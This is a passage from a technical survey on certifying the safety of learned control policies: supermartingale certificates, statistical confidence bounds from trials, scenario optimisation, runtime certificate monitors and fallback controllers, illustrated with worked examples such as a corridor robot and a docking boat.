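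Suppose that L_V = 10, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 2. Then K = 10 × (1.5 × 3 + 1) = 55. If V falls by only 0.05 at some grid points, τ must be below 0.05/55, or about 0.0009. The pendulum's state space in the experiments is the size of a square with sides of 1.4, so the grid needs about 2.4 million points.

The verifier also needs the expected value of V, but there is no formula for the average of a neural network over a random disturbance. It therefore divides the range of disturbances into pieces, finds an upper bound for V on each piece, and sums the bounds weighted by the probability of each piece. It computes these bounds with interval arithmetic, which takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output. The verifier checks conditions 2 and 3 in the same way, on every grid cell that touches the starting set or the failure set.

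If every check passes, the guarantee holds. Otherwise, the learner trains on counterexamples, the states where a check failed, and the verifier repeats the checks on a finer grid. The loop ends when the verifier finds a proof or time runs out.

### What the searches have certified

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, each with two state variables, and gave each search three hours. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. For comparison, they also ran a two-stage method that first finds a ranking supermartingale without considering failure, then calculates what probability of avoiding failure it proves. The table gives the highest probability that each search certified.

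| System | Two-stage method | Joint search | Joint search from a poorly trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited control | 83.4% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | Failed |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% | 80.9% |

The gap between the first two columns is large because a function trained only to decrease towards the goal need not be high in the failure set.

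The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the policies had only 20 rounds of initial training instead of 100. The search failed on all three systems when Žikelić and colleagues froze these policies and trained only V, but it succeeded on two when they let the loop change the policy too. The loop then certifies a different policy from the one reinforcement learning produced, so this option doesn't help anyone who needs a guarantee for an existing network and cannot retrain it. The linear system's percentage was higher after 20 rounds of initial training than after 100, so the percentages reflect how far the search got and are a poor way to rank policies.

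*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) explains why probabilities close to 1 are hard to guarantee. V has to rise from 1 to M between the starting set and the failure set, so L_V is at least (M − 1) divided by the distance between them. If the sets are 0.5 apart, L_V must be at least 18 for p = 0.9 and about 2 million for p = 0.999999. The grid has to become finer in proportion to L_V.

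Their remedy is to train the logarithm of V instead. The logarithm only has to climb from 0 to log M, which is 13.8 for p = 0.999999, so the necessary slope drops from 2 million to about 28. The expected-decrease condition for a network U = log V becomes

log E[exp(U(x′))] ≤ U(x) − ε,

which means that V shrinks by at least a fixed factor on average instead of by a fixed amount. The corridor's certificate already has this property. Its logarithm is a straight line that rises by 1.1 per position, and the left side of the condition lies 0.14 below U at every undecided position, whereas the decrease in V itself ranges from 0.044 to 1.2. A single Lipschitz constant for V has to allow for the steep part near the failure set even at states where V is nearly flat, and the logarithm avoids this. In one worked example with p = 0.9999, Badings and colleagues find that the new check tolerates cells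 more than 60 times wider in each dimension. In two dimensions that means at least 3,600 times fewer cells.

They also tighten the Lipschitz constants. Computing the exact constant of a neural network is intractable, so the earlier verifier multiplied together the largest amplification in each layer. This overestimates the constant whenever a strongly amplified signal passes through a weak connection in the next layer. In a small example network with one hidden layer, the product is 5 × 2 = 10. Accounting for how much each neuron affects the next layer reduces the bound to 6. A further refinement uses the fact that a ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, is the average of the input and its absolute value. Combining the two refinements reduces the bound to 4.

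The third improvement is to refine the grid only where a check fails. A check can fail because the cell is too wide or because V violates the condition at that point. In the second case no grid is fine enough, so the verifier stops refining and returns its counterexamples to the learner. With all three changes, Badings and colleagues certified probabilities as high as 99.9999%, which lowers the bound on the failure probability from about one in ten to one in a million.

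### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already trains a function of the state, the critic. With the right reward, an exact critic is itself a certificate.

Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, work with a bounded function v and a discount factor γ below 1. The function must be at least p on the starting set, at most 1 on the goal set and at most 0 on the failure set, and elsewhere it must satisfy

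v(x) ≤ γ E[v(x′)].

This proves a success probability of at least p. Applying the inequality repeatedly from a start x₀ bounds v(x₀) from above by an expected value over runs. A run that reaches the goal after τ steps contributes at most γ^τ ≤ 1, and a failed run contributes at most 0. A run still undecided after n steps contributes at most γⁿ times the bound on v, and this product goes to 0 as n grows. So v(x₀) is at most the probability of success.

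The best choice for v at a given γ is the discounted value from the previous section, which averages γ^τ over all runs and counts unsuccessful ones as 0. From position 2 in the corridor, it proves only 72% with γ = 0.9, but 95.4% with γ = 0.99 and 98.2% with γ = 0.999.

This construction leads to a completeness result, a proof that a certificate exists whenever the guarantee is true. The proof is easy for a single starting state. The value tends to the true reach-avoid probability as γ tends to 1, so if that probability is above p, some γ below 1 gives a value above p. For a set of starting states, each state may need a different γ, and these might approach 1, leaving no single γ below 1 that works for all of them. Xue and Ong prove that a single γ works when the starting set is closed and bounded, the goal set and the safe set are open, the dynamics are continuous in the state, and the true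 probability is strictly above p at every starting state.

The same function yields a reach-avoid supermartingale. Suppose that v is at least q on the starting set, and let V(x) = (1 − v(x))/(1 − q). Then V is at most 1 on the starting set and equals 1/(1 − q) in the failure set. At undecided states v rises on average by a factor of 1/γ, so V falls on average by v(x)(1 − γ)/(γ(1 − q)). For any p < q, the states with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p) all have v(x) ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p), so the decrease at undecided states among them is bounded below by a fixed positive amount. V may be discontinuous, but the proof above does not require continuity. Under Xue and Ong's assumptions, then, conditions 1 to 4 can in principle be met with an arbitrarily small loss in p.

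In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and colleagues build a certificate from a reinforcement learning value function, for tasks that a policy completes with probability 1. If each step in the goal set earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is γ, the value never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), and the certificate is 1/(1 − γ) minus the value. It falls as the system gets closer to the goal, because the same rewards arrive sooner and are discounted less. If the expected time to the goal is at most H steps, the certificate falls on average by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H − 1) per step.

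They tested this in a maze of 20 by 20 cells, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight tasks, they took one policy that completes it for certain and one that does not, computed the values exactly, and checked the resulting certificates at every reachable state. The checks passed for all eight good policies and failed for the other eight. One task was to reach a marked zone without ever falling into a hole, and the bad policy for that task succeeds with probability 0.45.

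Abate and colleagues leave learned critics in continuous spaces to future work, and the margin for error there looks small. With γ = 0.99, the exact value rises by only about 1% per step on average, so errors of that size at neighbouring states can make the critic fail the check. An inexact critic is still safe to try as a candidate, because the guarantee holds if it passes the check. If it fails, it may still be a better starting point for the learner than a random network.

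### Richer tasks

Many tasks require more than a single safe visit to the goal. A drone may have to return to its charger repeatedly, or reach a region and then stay there. A list of conditions of the form "if the system visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often" can express a very wide class of such requirements. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives the first complete supermartingale certificates for this class, on systems with countably many states.

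One of their examples is a gambler who bets one dollar at a time. The coin is fair while he is solvent, but once he is in debt it favours the casino, and he wins with probability, say, 0.4. The casino wants to know whether he will end up in debt for good. He is certain to fall into debt, but the expected time until he does is infinite. A ranking supermartingale would bound that expected time by V/ε, so none exists for reaching debt.

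Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the task. For each pair A and B, the user picks a region I and, inside it, a region J that does not overlap A. The proof must show that the probability of ever returning from J to A is below some fixed number less than 1, and that from anywhere in I the system is certain to visit B, visit J or leave I. The requirement then holds with at least the probability of staying in I for ever. For the gambler, A is solvency, B is empty, J is debt and I is the whole state space. From a debt of one dollar he returns to solvency with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and from a deeper debt with a lower probability. Each spell in debt therefore has at least a one-in-three chance of being permanent, so he eventually stays in debt for ever.

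The parts that require arrival with probability 1 use existing certificates that do not need a fixed decrease and are complete for countable state spaces. In these spaces, if a requirement holds with probability 1, a certificate for it exists. If it holds with a lower probability, certificates exist for every bound below that value. Splitting a requirement into parts also works for continuous state spaces, but complete certificates for arrival with probability 1 are missing there, so the completeness result does not yet cover most vehicles and robots.

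### Limits of the method

A failed search does not show that the policy is bad. The true probability may be too low, but the network may just as well be too small, the grid too coarse or the search time too short. Completeness results are little help here because they guarantee a certificate among all functions, and a search covers only a few of them. For example, in Xue and Ong's experiment with a two-variable system, the lowest success rate among 10,000 simulated starting states was 84.45%, but their search for polynomial certificates of degree 8 could not prove even 70%. Degree 10 was enough to prove 70%, and degree 20 to prove 83%.

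A poor choice of γ can also make the search fail. In the same experiment, γ = 0.9 produced no certificate at any degree, and none could exist, because the system needs at least seven steps to reach its goal and 0.9⁷ is only 0.48. Xue and Ong's second formulation, which replaces γ with an auxiliary function, proved 80% at degree 12, while the first needed degree 14. Simulating the policy is a quick precaution before searching for a certificate. If the policy succeeds in only 80% of a thousand trial runs, there is little point in searching for a certificate of 95%.

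The growth in computation with dimension is the more serious objection. The verifier for neural certificates still needs the grid that certificates were meant to avoid. Unlike the backward recursion, it does not accumulate errors from step to step, so one check covers an infinite horizon, and the cells only have to be fine enough to confirm an inequality that holds with some margin. But the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The example above needed 2.4 million points for two variables, and with the same spacing it would need more than 10¹⁹ for the six variables of a vehicle moving in a vertical plane. Local refinement and better Lipschitz constants may make a few more dimensions feasible, but they do not remove the exponential growth. Polynomial certificates avoid the grid, but they also grow quickly with dimension. A general polynomial of degree 20 has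 231 coefficients in two variables and 230,230 in six.

Finally, condition 4 averages over the disturbances using the model's assumed dynamics and probabilities, so the conclusion may be wrong if those assumptions are. It also averages under a single policy, so joining certificates at a switch needs a separate argument.

The slack in a certificate gives some protection against modelling errors. In the corridor, V(i) = 3^(i − 2) still falls on average if the robot slips with probability 0.24 instead of 0.2, so the 96.3% guarantee still holds. This certificate works up to a slip probability of 0.25. At 0.3 the robot succeeds only 93.5% of the time, so the guarantee is false. The function with base 3.9 proves a higher probability but works only up to a slip probability of about 0.204. An engineer who doubts the model may therefore prefer the looser certificate.

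## Guarantees when the dynamics are unknown

The certificates of the previous section require a formula for the dynamics and a known distribution of disturbances. Testers often have neither and can only run the machine or a simulator. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes telecom operators who must approve control software that vendors supply as a sealed program or a remote service. Data from runs can replace some of this knowledge, but the sampled runs may be unrepresentative, so every bound derived from them needs a second number that limits the probability that the bound is wrong.

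### Confidence and probability

Suppose a policy reaches its goal in 100 of 100 independent trials. If its true success probability is p, a record this good has probability p¹⁰⁰. For p = 0.96 that is only 1.7%, so either p is higher or the tester was very lucky. The lower bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which the luck has a probability of exactly 5%:

p¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.970.

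The 97.0% is a lower bound on the policy's true success probability, which is fixed, while the trial results vary from one test to the next. The 95% confidence level means that a tester who uses this method on many policies will state a bound that is too high in at most 5% of the tests. The same 100 successes also give a bound of 97.7% at 90% confidence, or 93.3% at 99.9% confidence.

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra trials than proving higher reliability. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% while keeping the bound at 97.0% takes 231 successes instead of 100. Cutting the bound on the failure probability from 3% to 0.3% takes 998 successes at 95% confidence. The best logarithmic certificates in the previous section proved a success probability of 99.9999%. Matching that takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

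If some trials fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which that many failures or fewer would have a probability of 5%. GS and colleagues calculate how many trials are needed to show, at 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred.

They also suggest adding trials only while certification still looks feasible. This saves effort, but the formula assumes that the number of trials is fixed in advance. Suppose a tester approves a policy after 45 trials if none has failed, and otherwise continues to 77 trials and approves it if only one has failed. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time is approved after 45 trials with probability 9.9% and after 77 with probability 4.6%. The chance of wrongly approving it is therefore 14.5%, rather than the stated 10%.

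### What a trial record covers

The 97.0% bound applies to the average over starts drawn in the same way as in the trials. The probability from a particular start can be lower, as with the corridor robot, where the average was 92% but one start had only 75%. To get a bound for one particular start, the tester has to run all the trials from there.

The bound also depends on the horizon of the trials. A reach-avoid bound from trials of 500 steps holds for longer horizons, but not necessarily for shorter ones. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) give the general condition for extending a bound to longer horizons, which is that observing more of a run can never lower its score. Reaching a goal meets this condition, but staying safe for ever does not, because a run that has been safe for 500 steps may fail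 at step 501.

A failure rate measured in testing may not hold at deployment, where conditions can differ. GS and colleagues ran a policy for a simulated four-legged robot 10,000 times and counted a run as failed if the robot did not complete its task or exceeded a safety budget. The policy failed in 0.8% of runs, but in 92% when they added random noise to the robot's observations, scaled to 5% of each variable's range. The 0.8% figure is a sound estimate only for noiseless sensors.

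Schnitzer and colleagues consider environments that vary, as when a robot moves to a new warehouse. They treat each environment as a random draw from an unknown distribution, sample some environments, and run the policy many times in each. The runs give a lower bound on the success probability in each sampled environment, and a second calculation extends the result to a new environment. Suppose that all 200 sampled warehouses meet a requirement of 90% success, each at 99.99% confidence. Their theorem then implies that a new warehouse also meets the requirement with probability at least 92.8%, at 99% confidence overall. This bound would be 97.7% if the success probabilities in the 200 warehouses were known exactly, so having to estimate them lowers it by about five percentage points.

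The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of state variables, a large advantage over the grids of the previous section. But the guarantee holds only if the new warehouse comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave distribution shift between simulator and reality to future work.

### Choosing a design from the data

The binomial bound assumes that nobody used the trials to choose the policy. If a designer tunes a controller until it passes 100 recorded tests, passing them is much weaker evidence that it will succeed in new ones. Scenario optimisation corrects for this. The designer samples N scenarios, such as recorded gusts or whole runs, and picks the design with the best objective value among those that satisfy the requirement in every scenario. The theory then bounds the violation probability, the chance that this design breaks the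 requirement in a new scenario.

A design chosen in advance with a violation probability above ε would satisfy all N scenarios with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. The correction for choosing the design after seeing the scenarios is small if the problem is convex, which roughly means that a mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable and that the cost has no false minima. As *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) explains, at most d scenarios then determine the best design, where d is the number of quantities the designer can adjust. The other scenarios act almost like fresh tests, because removing any one of them leaves the design unchanged. The chance that the violation probability exceeds ε is at most the chance of seeing fewer than d failures in N trials that each fail with probability ε.

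For example, a harbour operator wants a deadline by which a docking boat will almost always have arrived. The operator records 299 runs and sets the deadline at the longest time. The deadline is the only adjustable quantity, so d = 1. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, at least 99% of future runs will meet the deadline, at 95% confidence. With ten adjustable quantities, the same guarantee takes about 1,570 scenarios. Reducing the chance of error, β, from 5% to one in a million raises that only to about 3,260 because, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) notes, the number grows with the logarithm of 1/β. The bound holds for any distribution of scenarios.

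Training a neural network is a nonconvex problem. *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* (2020) points out that the limit of d decisive scenarios no longer holds for such problems, so the designer has to count them after finding a solution, and there may be many. It is usually simpler to freeze the trained network and test it on fresh runs. Scenario optimisation is suited to tuning the few parameters outside the network, such as the size of a region that a switching rule treats as safe.

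### Why samples cannot prove certain arrival

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, October 2026) proves that sampling cannot guarantee almost-sure reachability, which means reaching the goal with probability 1. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with states, actions and next-state probabilities. The result applies to MDPs with finitely many states and a fixed policy, where the tester can sample next states but does not know their probabilities.

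The core of the proof is a state like the jam J from earlier, except that it may clear. At each step the robot escapes to the goal with probability ε and otherwise stays. If ε is positive, however small, the robot arrives eventually with probability 1, and if ε is 0 it never does. Until the tester sees an escape, the two cases look the same. The chance of seeing none in N samples is (1 − ε)^N, so to see one with probability 1 − δ the tester needs

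N ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε).

With δ = 0.05, this is about 3,000 samples for ε = 0.001 and about 3 million for ε = 0.000001. The tester does not know ε, so no sample size computed from the model's size and the desired confidence is always enough. For the same reason, the tester cannot check a ranking supermartingale that someone else proposes. The theorem does not affect the binomial bound, which is always below 1 and covers only runs no longer than the trials.

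The problem disappears if the tester knows a lower bound p_min > 0 on all non-zero transition probabilities. With p_min = 0.01, for example, the tester can conclude at 95% confidence that no escape exists after 299 samples without one. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) had already used this assumption to get confidence bounds for properties with no time limit.

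Akshay and colleagues build a certificate by estimating the transition probabilities from samples and computing V(x), the expected number of steps from x to the goal in the estimated model. In that model, V falls by exactly 1 per step on average. Let η be the sum of the errors in all the estimated probabilities, and B the largest value of V. The expected next value of V differs between the true and estimated models by at most Bη, so in the true system V still falls by at least 1 − Bη per step on average. V is therefore a valid certificate for the true system whenever η < 1/B.

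The tester needs an upper bound on B to know in advance how small η must be. Let D be the length of the shortest path to the goal from the state farthest from it. From any state, the system follows a shortest path to the goal with probability at least p_min^D, so the expected time to the goal is at most D/p_min^D. Because the estimated probabilities may be somewhat too low, Akshay and colleagues use p_min/2 instead of p_min. The number of samples is then polynomial in the size of the model and in D/(p_min/2)^D, which grows exponentially with D.

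This is pessimistic for the corridor. If a wall replaces the failure state, a robot that slips at position 4 stays there. The smallest transition probability is 0.2 and D is 4, so the limit on B is 4/0.1⁴ = 40,000, and η must be below 0.000025. The true expected time from position 4 is 6.1 steps, so an η of 0.16 would be small enough.

Akshay and colleagues found the same slack in seven test models. When they altered the transition probabilities slightly, V remained a certificate in all seven, although the condition η < 1/B held in only four. In a model with 100 states, one rare transition raised B to 10,667, yet V still fell by at least 0.958 per step on average. Because they introduced the errors by hand, these experiments test the transfer from one model to another but not the sampling. It remains open whether the exponential growth is unavoidable and whether the result extends to reach-avoid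 tasks.

The assumption is plausible for a communication protocol that makes random choices with known odds, but not for a vehicle in the wind, because a continuous disturbance has no smallest non-zero probability.

### One guarantee for a family of models

Sometimes an engineer knows the form of the dynamics but not the value of a parameter, such as the mass of a drone. Trials with one drone give a guarantee only for that drone. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) states that simulation cannot verify models that combine chance with choices that have no assigned probabilities, and an unknown mass is such a choice. The remedy is to prove the guarantee for every mass in a range.

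*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) uses a single proof to cover a whole family of systems that differ in an unknown parameter u. It adds u to the state and holds it constant. The certificate is then a function V(x, u) that must satisfy the conditions of a reach-avoid supermartingale for every u in the range.

In their example, a position s starts between 2 and 3 and has to reach 90. Each step adds the action, an unknown constant drift u between 0.25 and 0.5, and a random amount between −0.75 and 0.25. Their tool chose the action 0.6 at every step and found

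V(s, u) = 0.5u − 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ s,

which proves a success probability of at least 90% for every drift in the range. The example is an easy one, since even the worst step moves forward by 0.6 + 0.25 − 0.75 = 0.1 and the position must reach 90 within 880 steps. V falls so slowly that the time bound from the previous section comes out at trillions of steps.

Mallik and Žikelić also allow policies that depend on u, but these help only if the controller can measure u. Neither the constant action of 0.6 nor a trained network that never receives u as an input requires this measurement.

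If the distribution of the disturbances is also unknown, an engineer can combine a range for the parameters with samples of the noise. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, design controllers this way for linear systems. In their drone example, the mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. They divide the drone's positions and velocities into regions, and for each noise sample they compute a box that contains every possible next state for any mass in that range. Scenario optimisation then converts the fraction of boxes that lie entirely inside a region into a lower bound on the probability of moving there, and the fraction that touch the region into an upper bound. They choose the policy with the highest worst-case reach-avoid probability over all transition probabilities within these bounds.

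All of these intervals must be correct at once. With 480 regions and 480 actions, there could be 230,400 of them, so for an overall confidence of 99%, each bound can have an error probability of about 2 in 100 million. With 20,000 samples, the margin in the upper bound is then 0.021, only about twice the 0.011 for a single interval at 99% confidence.

The experiment's task was to reach a given position within 12 steps without exceeding a speed limit. Badings and colleagues kept the noise close to zero to isolate the effect of the mass. When the mass was at the edge of the range, a controller designed for exactly 1 kg fell short of its guaranteed probability from 6% of the starting states. The robust controller met its guarantee from every starting state. The method designs a new controller, so it can be used to build a fallback but not to certify an existing network. It also depends on a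 grid, which limits the number of variables it can handle.

### Monitoring a certificate during operation

A certificate that is correct for the model may not hold for the real system. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks the certificate while the system runs. It observes the sequence of states in a single run and tests whether V falls on average by the required amount ε. A single increase in V doesn't disprove the certificate, because V may rise by chance, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence.

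It does so by betting. After each step from x to x′, it computes the score

W = (V(x′) − V(x) + ε)/b,

where b is a number fixed before the step and large enough that W cannot fall below −1. If V falls by at least ε on average, the average score is zero or negative. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1, chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 before each step, and afterwards multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW. It raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

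As long as the certificate's condition holds, no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average, so the wealth is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1. By the argument that bounded the failures in the previous section, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The 5% limit on false alarms therefore holds for the whole run, however long it lasts, so the monitor can check after every step without the penalty that the tester incurred by looking twice at the trial record.

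In one of their examples, a robot moves 0.01 forward or slips 0.01 back, and V is its distance from the target. The model gives a slip probability of 1/4, so V should fall by 0.005 per step on average. With b = 0.02, a slip scores 0.75 and a forward step scores −0.25. At a stake of 0.4, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a forward step by 0.9. If the slip probability is 1/4, the average factor is exactly 1. If a slope raises the slip probability to 1/2, the wealth typically grows by 8% per step and reaches 20 after about 38 steps.

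An alarm is evidence that V failed to decrease as required somewhere along the run. The proof of the guarantee then no longer applies, but the guarantee may still be true, and the alarm does not show that the policy will fail. In the corridor, for example, a slip probability of 0.255 invalidates the certificate V(i) = 3^(i − 2), but the robot still succeeds with probability 96.4%, slightly above the guaranteed 96.3%.

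The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because the monitor checks only the states that the run visits and small violations take a long time to detect. Giacobbe and colleagues prove a bound on the detection time that grows roughly 16 times larger when the average score is four times smaller. They tested a linear system whose controller had lost part of its force, with 50 runs per setting. With a loss of 20%, every monitor raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. With a loss of 5%, the condition failed at every step, but the best monitor raised an alarm in only 19 of the 50 runs.

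The choice of stakes affects how quickly a monitor detects a fault but not its false-alarm rate. In a model of a heated building that lost 12% more heat than expected, the condition failed only in some states. A monitor that set its stakes from past scores in nearby states detected the fault in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations, while one that weighted all past scores equally never detected it. A median of 732 observations is too many for a mission that lasts 200 steps.

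A heavier load or a stronger wind can set off an alarm that justifies handing control to a fallback. The same change may also invalidate the fallback's own certificate, unless its designers proved it for a range of models that includes the new conditions.

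## What a fallback controller must be certified to do

A fallback controller takes over in whatever state the learned policy has left the system, so its certificate must hold for initial states its designer did not choose. Papers on switching use several similar-sounding certificates. Some set no deadline for reaching the target, some allow very large detours on the way, and most don't require the system to avoid the failure set.

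### Convergence, distance bounds and regions

Let d(x) be the distance from a state x to the goal set, and let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the states under the fallback. *Eventual convergence* requires the distance to tend to zero with probability at least 1 − ε:

P(d(xₜ) → 0 as t → ∞) ≥ 1 − ε for every x₀.

Malaniya and colleagues make this assumption about the fallback in their simplest result. The assumption sets no deadline and doesn't require the system to enter the goal set, so it holds for the robot that halves its distance to the goal at every step but never reaches it.

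To get a deadline we need a bound on the distance that shrinks over time. Control theorists write it as a class-KL function β(d, t), which is continuous, strictly increasing in the initial distance d, equal to 0 when d = 0, and decreasing to 0 as the time t grows. For example, β(d, t) = d × 0.8ᵗ is of class KL. The *expected-distance bound* requires

E[d(xₜ)] ≤ β(d(x₀), t) for every x₀ and every t,

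and the *certain bound* requires

P(d(xₜ) ≤ β(d(x₀), t) for every t) = 1 for every x₀.

The same function β must work for all initial states. Its value at t = 0 also limits the overshoot, or how far the system may move away before it comes back.

None of these three mentions the failure set. The *regional guarantee* does, but only for starts in a set R:

P(τ_G < ∞ and τ_G < τ_F) ≥ 1 − ε for every x₀ in R.

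The recoverable region R is the set of states from which the fallback still meets its guarantee. The term comes from work on the Simplex architecture, which pairs a verified baseline controller with an unverified advanced one. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues) defines the region for systems without probabilities, where the baseline controller must meet its specification from every state in R.

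### Controllers that meet one certificate and fail the next

If the boat from the first section faces no rocks and gusts strike half the time, its distance to the dock rises or falls by one metre with equal probability until it docks. It docks with probability 1, so eventual convergence holds with ε = 0. But the expected distance stays constant, so no class-KL function bounds it. If the boat starts 5 metres away, the expected distance is still 5 metres after a thousand steps, because in the few runs where the boat has not docked, it is on average far from the dock.

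The proof that the boat docks follows a rule from *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs* (McIver and Morgan, 2016). From anywhere closer than a large distance H, a run of H calm steps docks the boat, and such a run has probability at least 2⁻ᴴ. The boat gets a new chance every H steps, so with probability 1 it eventually either docks or drifts out to H. Its expected distance stays at 5, so it reaches H before docking with probability at most 5/H. This bound approaches 0 as H grows, so the boat docks with probability 1. The general rule requires a non-negative function V that is zero only at the target and does not rise on average. V must also fall by at least some minimum amount with at least some minimum probability, and both minimums may shrink as V grows.

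Another controller might halve the distance with probability 0.8 and double it with probability 0.2 at each step. The expected next distance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 times the present one, so the expected-distance bound holds with β(d, t) = d × 0.8ᵗ. The certain bound fails for every β because any number of doublings in a row is possible, although ten in a row have a probability of only about one in ten million. The overshoot therefore has no certain limit.

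The certain bound is possible under noise if the noise is bounded and the goal set is large enough to absorb it. Suppose that

x′ = 0.5x + w,

where w is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 and the goal set runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Then |x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.1, so the distance to the goal set at least halves at every step and β(d, t) = d/2ᵗ works. *Some remarks on stochastic converse Lyapunov theorems* (2025) also uses a linear system with bounded uniform noise as an example of a stabilising policy.

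If we add a failure set between 1 and 1.2, half of the runs from x = 2 fail immediately, because the next state is uniform between 0.9 and 1.1. The certain bound still holds, but the reach-avoid probability from 2 is only 0.5. However, the regional guarantee doesn't cover starts outside R or anything after the first visit to the goal, so it isn't the strongest of the four in every respect.

The certificates also differ in what an operator can plan with. Suppose a vehicle is 8 metres away and has to come within 0.25 metres. With the certain bound d/2ᵗ, it is there after 5 steps. With the expected-distance bound d × 0.8ᵗ, Markov's inequality gives

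P(d(xₜ) > 0.25) ≤ 8 × 0.8ᵗ/0.25 = 32 × 0.8ᵗ,

which falls below 5% after 29 steps. Eventual convergence gives no number at all. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) also tries Markov's inequality first, on the squared gap between noisy and noiseless trajectories, and discusses its limitations. For the vehicle here, reducing the bound on the probability tenfold at a given step means accepting a distance ten times as large.

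In a 2025 version of their paper, Malaniya and colleagues used an intermediate certificate, under which the distance stays below β at all times with probability at least 1 − ε. The halving-and-doubling controller meets it. The expected value of d(xₜ)/0.8ᵗ is constant, so the probability that this ratio ever exceeds 20 times its starting value is at most 1/20. The distance therefore stays within 20d × 0.8ᵗ at all times with probability at least 95%.

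All the convergence certificates fail if noise keeps pushing the system out of its goal set. In the linear example, if w is normal with standard deviation 0.1 instead of uniform, the state keeps leaving the goal set and spends about 8% of the time outside it. No controller can keep the state inside a bounded goal set when unbounded noise acts at every step. A reach-avoid guarantee can still hold, because it covers the system only until its first visit to the goal set.

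### Why 90% from everywhere means 100%

If a stationary policy converges with probability at least 0.9 from every starting state, then it converges with probability 1 from every one of them.

Let C be the event that a run converges, meaning that d(xₜ) tends to zero, and let h(x) be the probability of C from state x. Suppose h(x) ≥ 1 − ε at every state, for some ε below 1. Whether a run converges does not depend on its first t steps, so by the Markov property the probability of C given the run up to time t is h(xₜ). By Lévy's zero-one law, with probability 1, this probability tends to 1 as t grows if C happens and to 0 if it does not. But h is never below 1 − ε, which is positive, so h(xₜ) cannot tend to 0, and runs that do not converge have probability 0.

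The argument works even for ε = 0.99, because a run that always has at least a 1% chance of success from its current state succeeds with probability 1. McIver and Morgan use the corresponding law for reaching a target, and *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) applies it to programs that stop with at least some fixed positive probability from every reachable state.

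The probability of docking must have the same positive lower bound at every distance. If each step takes the boat one metre towards the dock with probability 1/3 and one metre away with probability 2/3, it docks from n metres with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This is positive at every distance but approaches zero as n grows, so it has no positive lower bound, and most boats never dock.

For the intermediate certificate, the law guarantees convergence but does not guarantee that the bound β holds. For example, the halving-and-doubling controller always converges eventually, but it may violate its bound before then.

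The result can fail for position alone if the fallback has memory. Suppose a fallback decides at random when it starts either to wait forever, with probability 0.1, or to drive reliably to the goal. It converges with probability exactly 0.9 from every position. This doesn't contradict the result, because the full state includes the fallback's decision, and the probability of convergence is 0 from any state where it has decided to wait.

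Irreversible failure is the more important exception. A boat wrecked on the rocks has no chance of docking, so a guarantee of eventual convergence from every state is false for every ε below 1. *A Zero-One Law for Markov Chains* (2020) shows that late in a run, the state is very probably one from which success is either almost certain or almost impossible. If a stationary fallback succeeds 95% of the time, the other 5% of runs must pass through states where its chance of success approaches zero. Its certificate has to exclude those states, so a guarantee with a success probability truly below 1 must specify the region where it holds.

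The same argument applies within the region. If the fallback always kept the system in R until it reached the goal, the chance of success would never drop below 1 − ε, and success would be certain. A success probability strictly between 0 and 1 therefore means that some runs leave R before reaching the goal.

For example, the corridor robot's success probabilities from positions 1 to 4 are 0.997, 0.985, 0.938 and 0.751, so for ε = 0.05 the recoverable region ends at position 2. About 24% of runs from position 2 slip to position 3 before they reach the goal. Most of these still succeed, and the 0.985 already accounts for the runs that fail, so reaching position 3 does not break the guarantee. However, a handover at position 3 would succeed with probability only 0.938, below the required 0.95.

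### The states at handover

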